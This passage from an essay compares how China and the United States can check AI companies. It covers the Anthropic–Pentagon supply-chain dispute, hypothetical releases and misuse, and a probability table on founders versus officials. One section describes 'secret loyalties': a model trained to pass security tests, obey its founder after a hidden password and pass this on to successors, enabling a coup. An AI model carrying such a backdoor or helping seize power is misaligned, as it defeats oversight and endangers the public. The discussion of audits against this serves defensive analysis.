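The American government also wants to influence which uses AI companies allow. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems.

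Anthropic sued, and two federal courts reached different conclusions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld, by two votes to one, a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law. TNW's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the appeals ruling still stood as of mid-November.

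The law firm adds that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. It is reasonable for a military to worry that a supplier could change a weapon's software during a war. But a developer needs the same ability to withdraw a model from a use it considers abusive. If the Pentagon bought only models that their developers could not alter or switch off, it would remove one possible check on itself.

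The dispute differs from the Chinese cases mainly in its openness. Anthropic could state its objections in public, one court agreed with it, and a judge on the other court dissented. While the case continued, the company released new models and filed to go public, whereas Ant lost its listing days after Jack Ma criticised regulators. But Anthropic has so far lost on the second designation. Its win in California also did not oblige the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's conditions, and the Pentagon can buy models from companies that set none.

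### Four cases in China and the United States

Suppose the founder of a Chinese AI company wants to publish the weights of a model that can help people design a more infectious virus. The company's researchers would know. If the model counted as a listed technology, officials would hear of the release beforehand and could try to stop it under the export rules. But they might not know the model was dangerous, because neither registration nor the CAC's filing tests require anyone to assess its biological capabilities.

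In the United States, employees would know, and invited evaluators might too. OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's board could stop the release, but at Meta or SpaceX the founder could go ahead anyway. The federal government has no general power to block it. On paper, Beijing is better placed than Washington to prevent the release.

A founder who trains a model to secretly serve him is much harder to catch. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) calls this a secret loyalty and describes how the head of an AI project could build systems that pass security tests and later help him seize power, perhaps after the army has started using them. If such a model helps train its successor, it can pass the loyalty on, so the founder might need only a few accomplices at the start.

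Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal such a loyalty. A model might obey the founder only after reading a password of 12 random letters and digits. There are 36<sup>12</sup>, or about 4.7 billion billion, possible passwords, so a tester who tried a million every second would need about 150,000 years to try them all. Inspectors would have a better chance if they examined the training records, questioned the engineers or looked inside the model for the hidden behaviour.

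Chinese officials have good reason to care whether DeepSeek's models are secretly loyal to Liang, because many local governments use them and such a loyalty would threaten the Party. If officials discovered one, they could detain him the same day. But no published rule requires them to check, and the people most likely to know are the few engineers who did the work. An American founder's engineers would also be the most likely to know, but they could go to a journalist or a prosecutor more safely than their Chinese counterparts. At Anthropic or OpenAI, they could also go to a board that can dismiss the chief executive, while at SpaceX they would have to rely on people outside the company. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that these systems don't all depend on one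 founder's model.

Officials might want to use a model to identify people planning a protest, even if its founder objects. In China, the founder and some of his staff would know about the request, but the public probably would not. He could delay or say the model was not good enough, but the National Intelligence Law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, and officials could stop him from travelling or raising money. If he had already published the weights, the police could download the model without his help. American officials could do the same with an open model, or find a more willing supplier. But an American founder could refuse publicly and sue, as Anthropic did, and journalists, judges and members of Congress might then look into the programme itself.

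The founder and officials might also agree on something harmful, such as having a popular chatbot hide reports that a local factory is polluting. If only city officials were involved, a ministry in Beijing could stop the plan once it found out. But if the ministry had approved the plan, nobody in China would have both the power and a reason to stop it. Researchers abroad might notice by comparing the chatbot with a downloaded copy of the model, but they could only publish what they found.

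Milhaupt and Zheng describe an older case of this kind. In the early 2000s a Chinese trade association, staffed by former officials, reviewed and approved the export prices of vitamin C. The challenge came from abroad because the victims were there. Buyers in the United States sued the producers for fixing prices, and China's commerce ministry took the producers' side in court. A judge in New York rejected the producers' defence that the government had compelled them to fix prices, but an appeals court ended the case in their favour in 2021.

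Americans have more ways to expose such an agreement, but they don't always manage to punish it. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the National Security Agency had been monitoring some Americans' international communications without warrants. Telephone companies had helped, and customers sued them, but in 2008 Congress gave the companies immunity, so they paid nothing. Congress also tightened the rules for later surveillance.

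### Whether two controllers are safer than one

Whether a model is safer when both a founder and the state have a say over it depends on how independent they are, how much each can see, and how often one gives in to the other. Suppose again that the founder and officials each have a 10% chance of wanting the model put to some seriously harmful use.

| Situation | Chance that the harmful use goes ahead |
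|---|---|
| They decide independently, and each can see and block the other's plans | 1% |
| The same, but officials see only half of the founder's plans | 5.5% |
| Each can block the other, but the founder agrees to half of the harmful uses that officials want | 5% |
| The founder must obey officials, who can also block him | 10% |

The 5.5% is the sum of two parts. The unseen half of the founder's plans adds 5%. The other half adds only 0.5%, because it goes ahead only if officials want it too. The 5% is half of the officials' 10%.

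The first row partly describes public chatbots in China, because officials see them before launch and a founder can decline to launch them. For models kept inside a company, the situation is worse than in the second row if officials see fewer than half of the founder's plans. The last row is the best guess for state surveillance, because a Chinese founder has no legal veto over officials and depends on them for too much to refuse often.

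Liang does have knowledge that the state needs. Officials who cannot train a frontier model themselves depend on him and his researchers, and researchers can work slowly, leave or report that something is impossible. Davidson and colleagues point out that people who wanted to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could do those people's work instead. Liang wants DeepSeek's models to help build their successors. If the models eventually do most of that work and follow whatever instructions they receive, he will need fewer researchers and officials will have less need of him.
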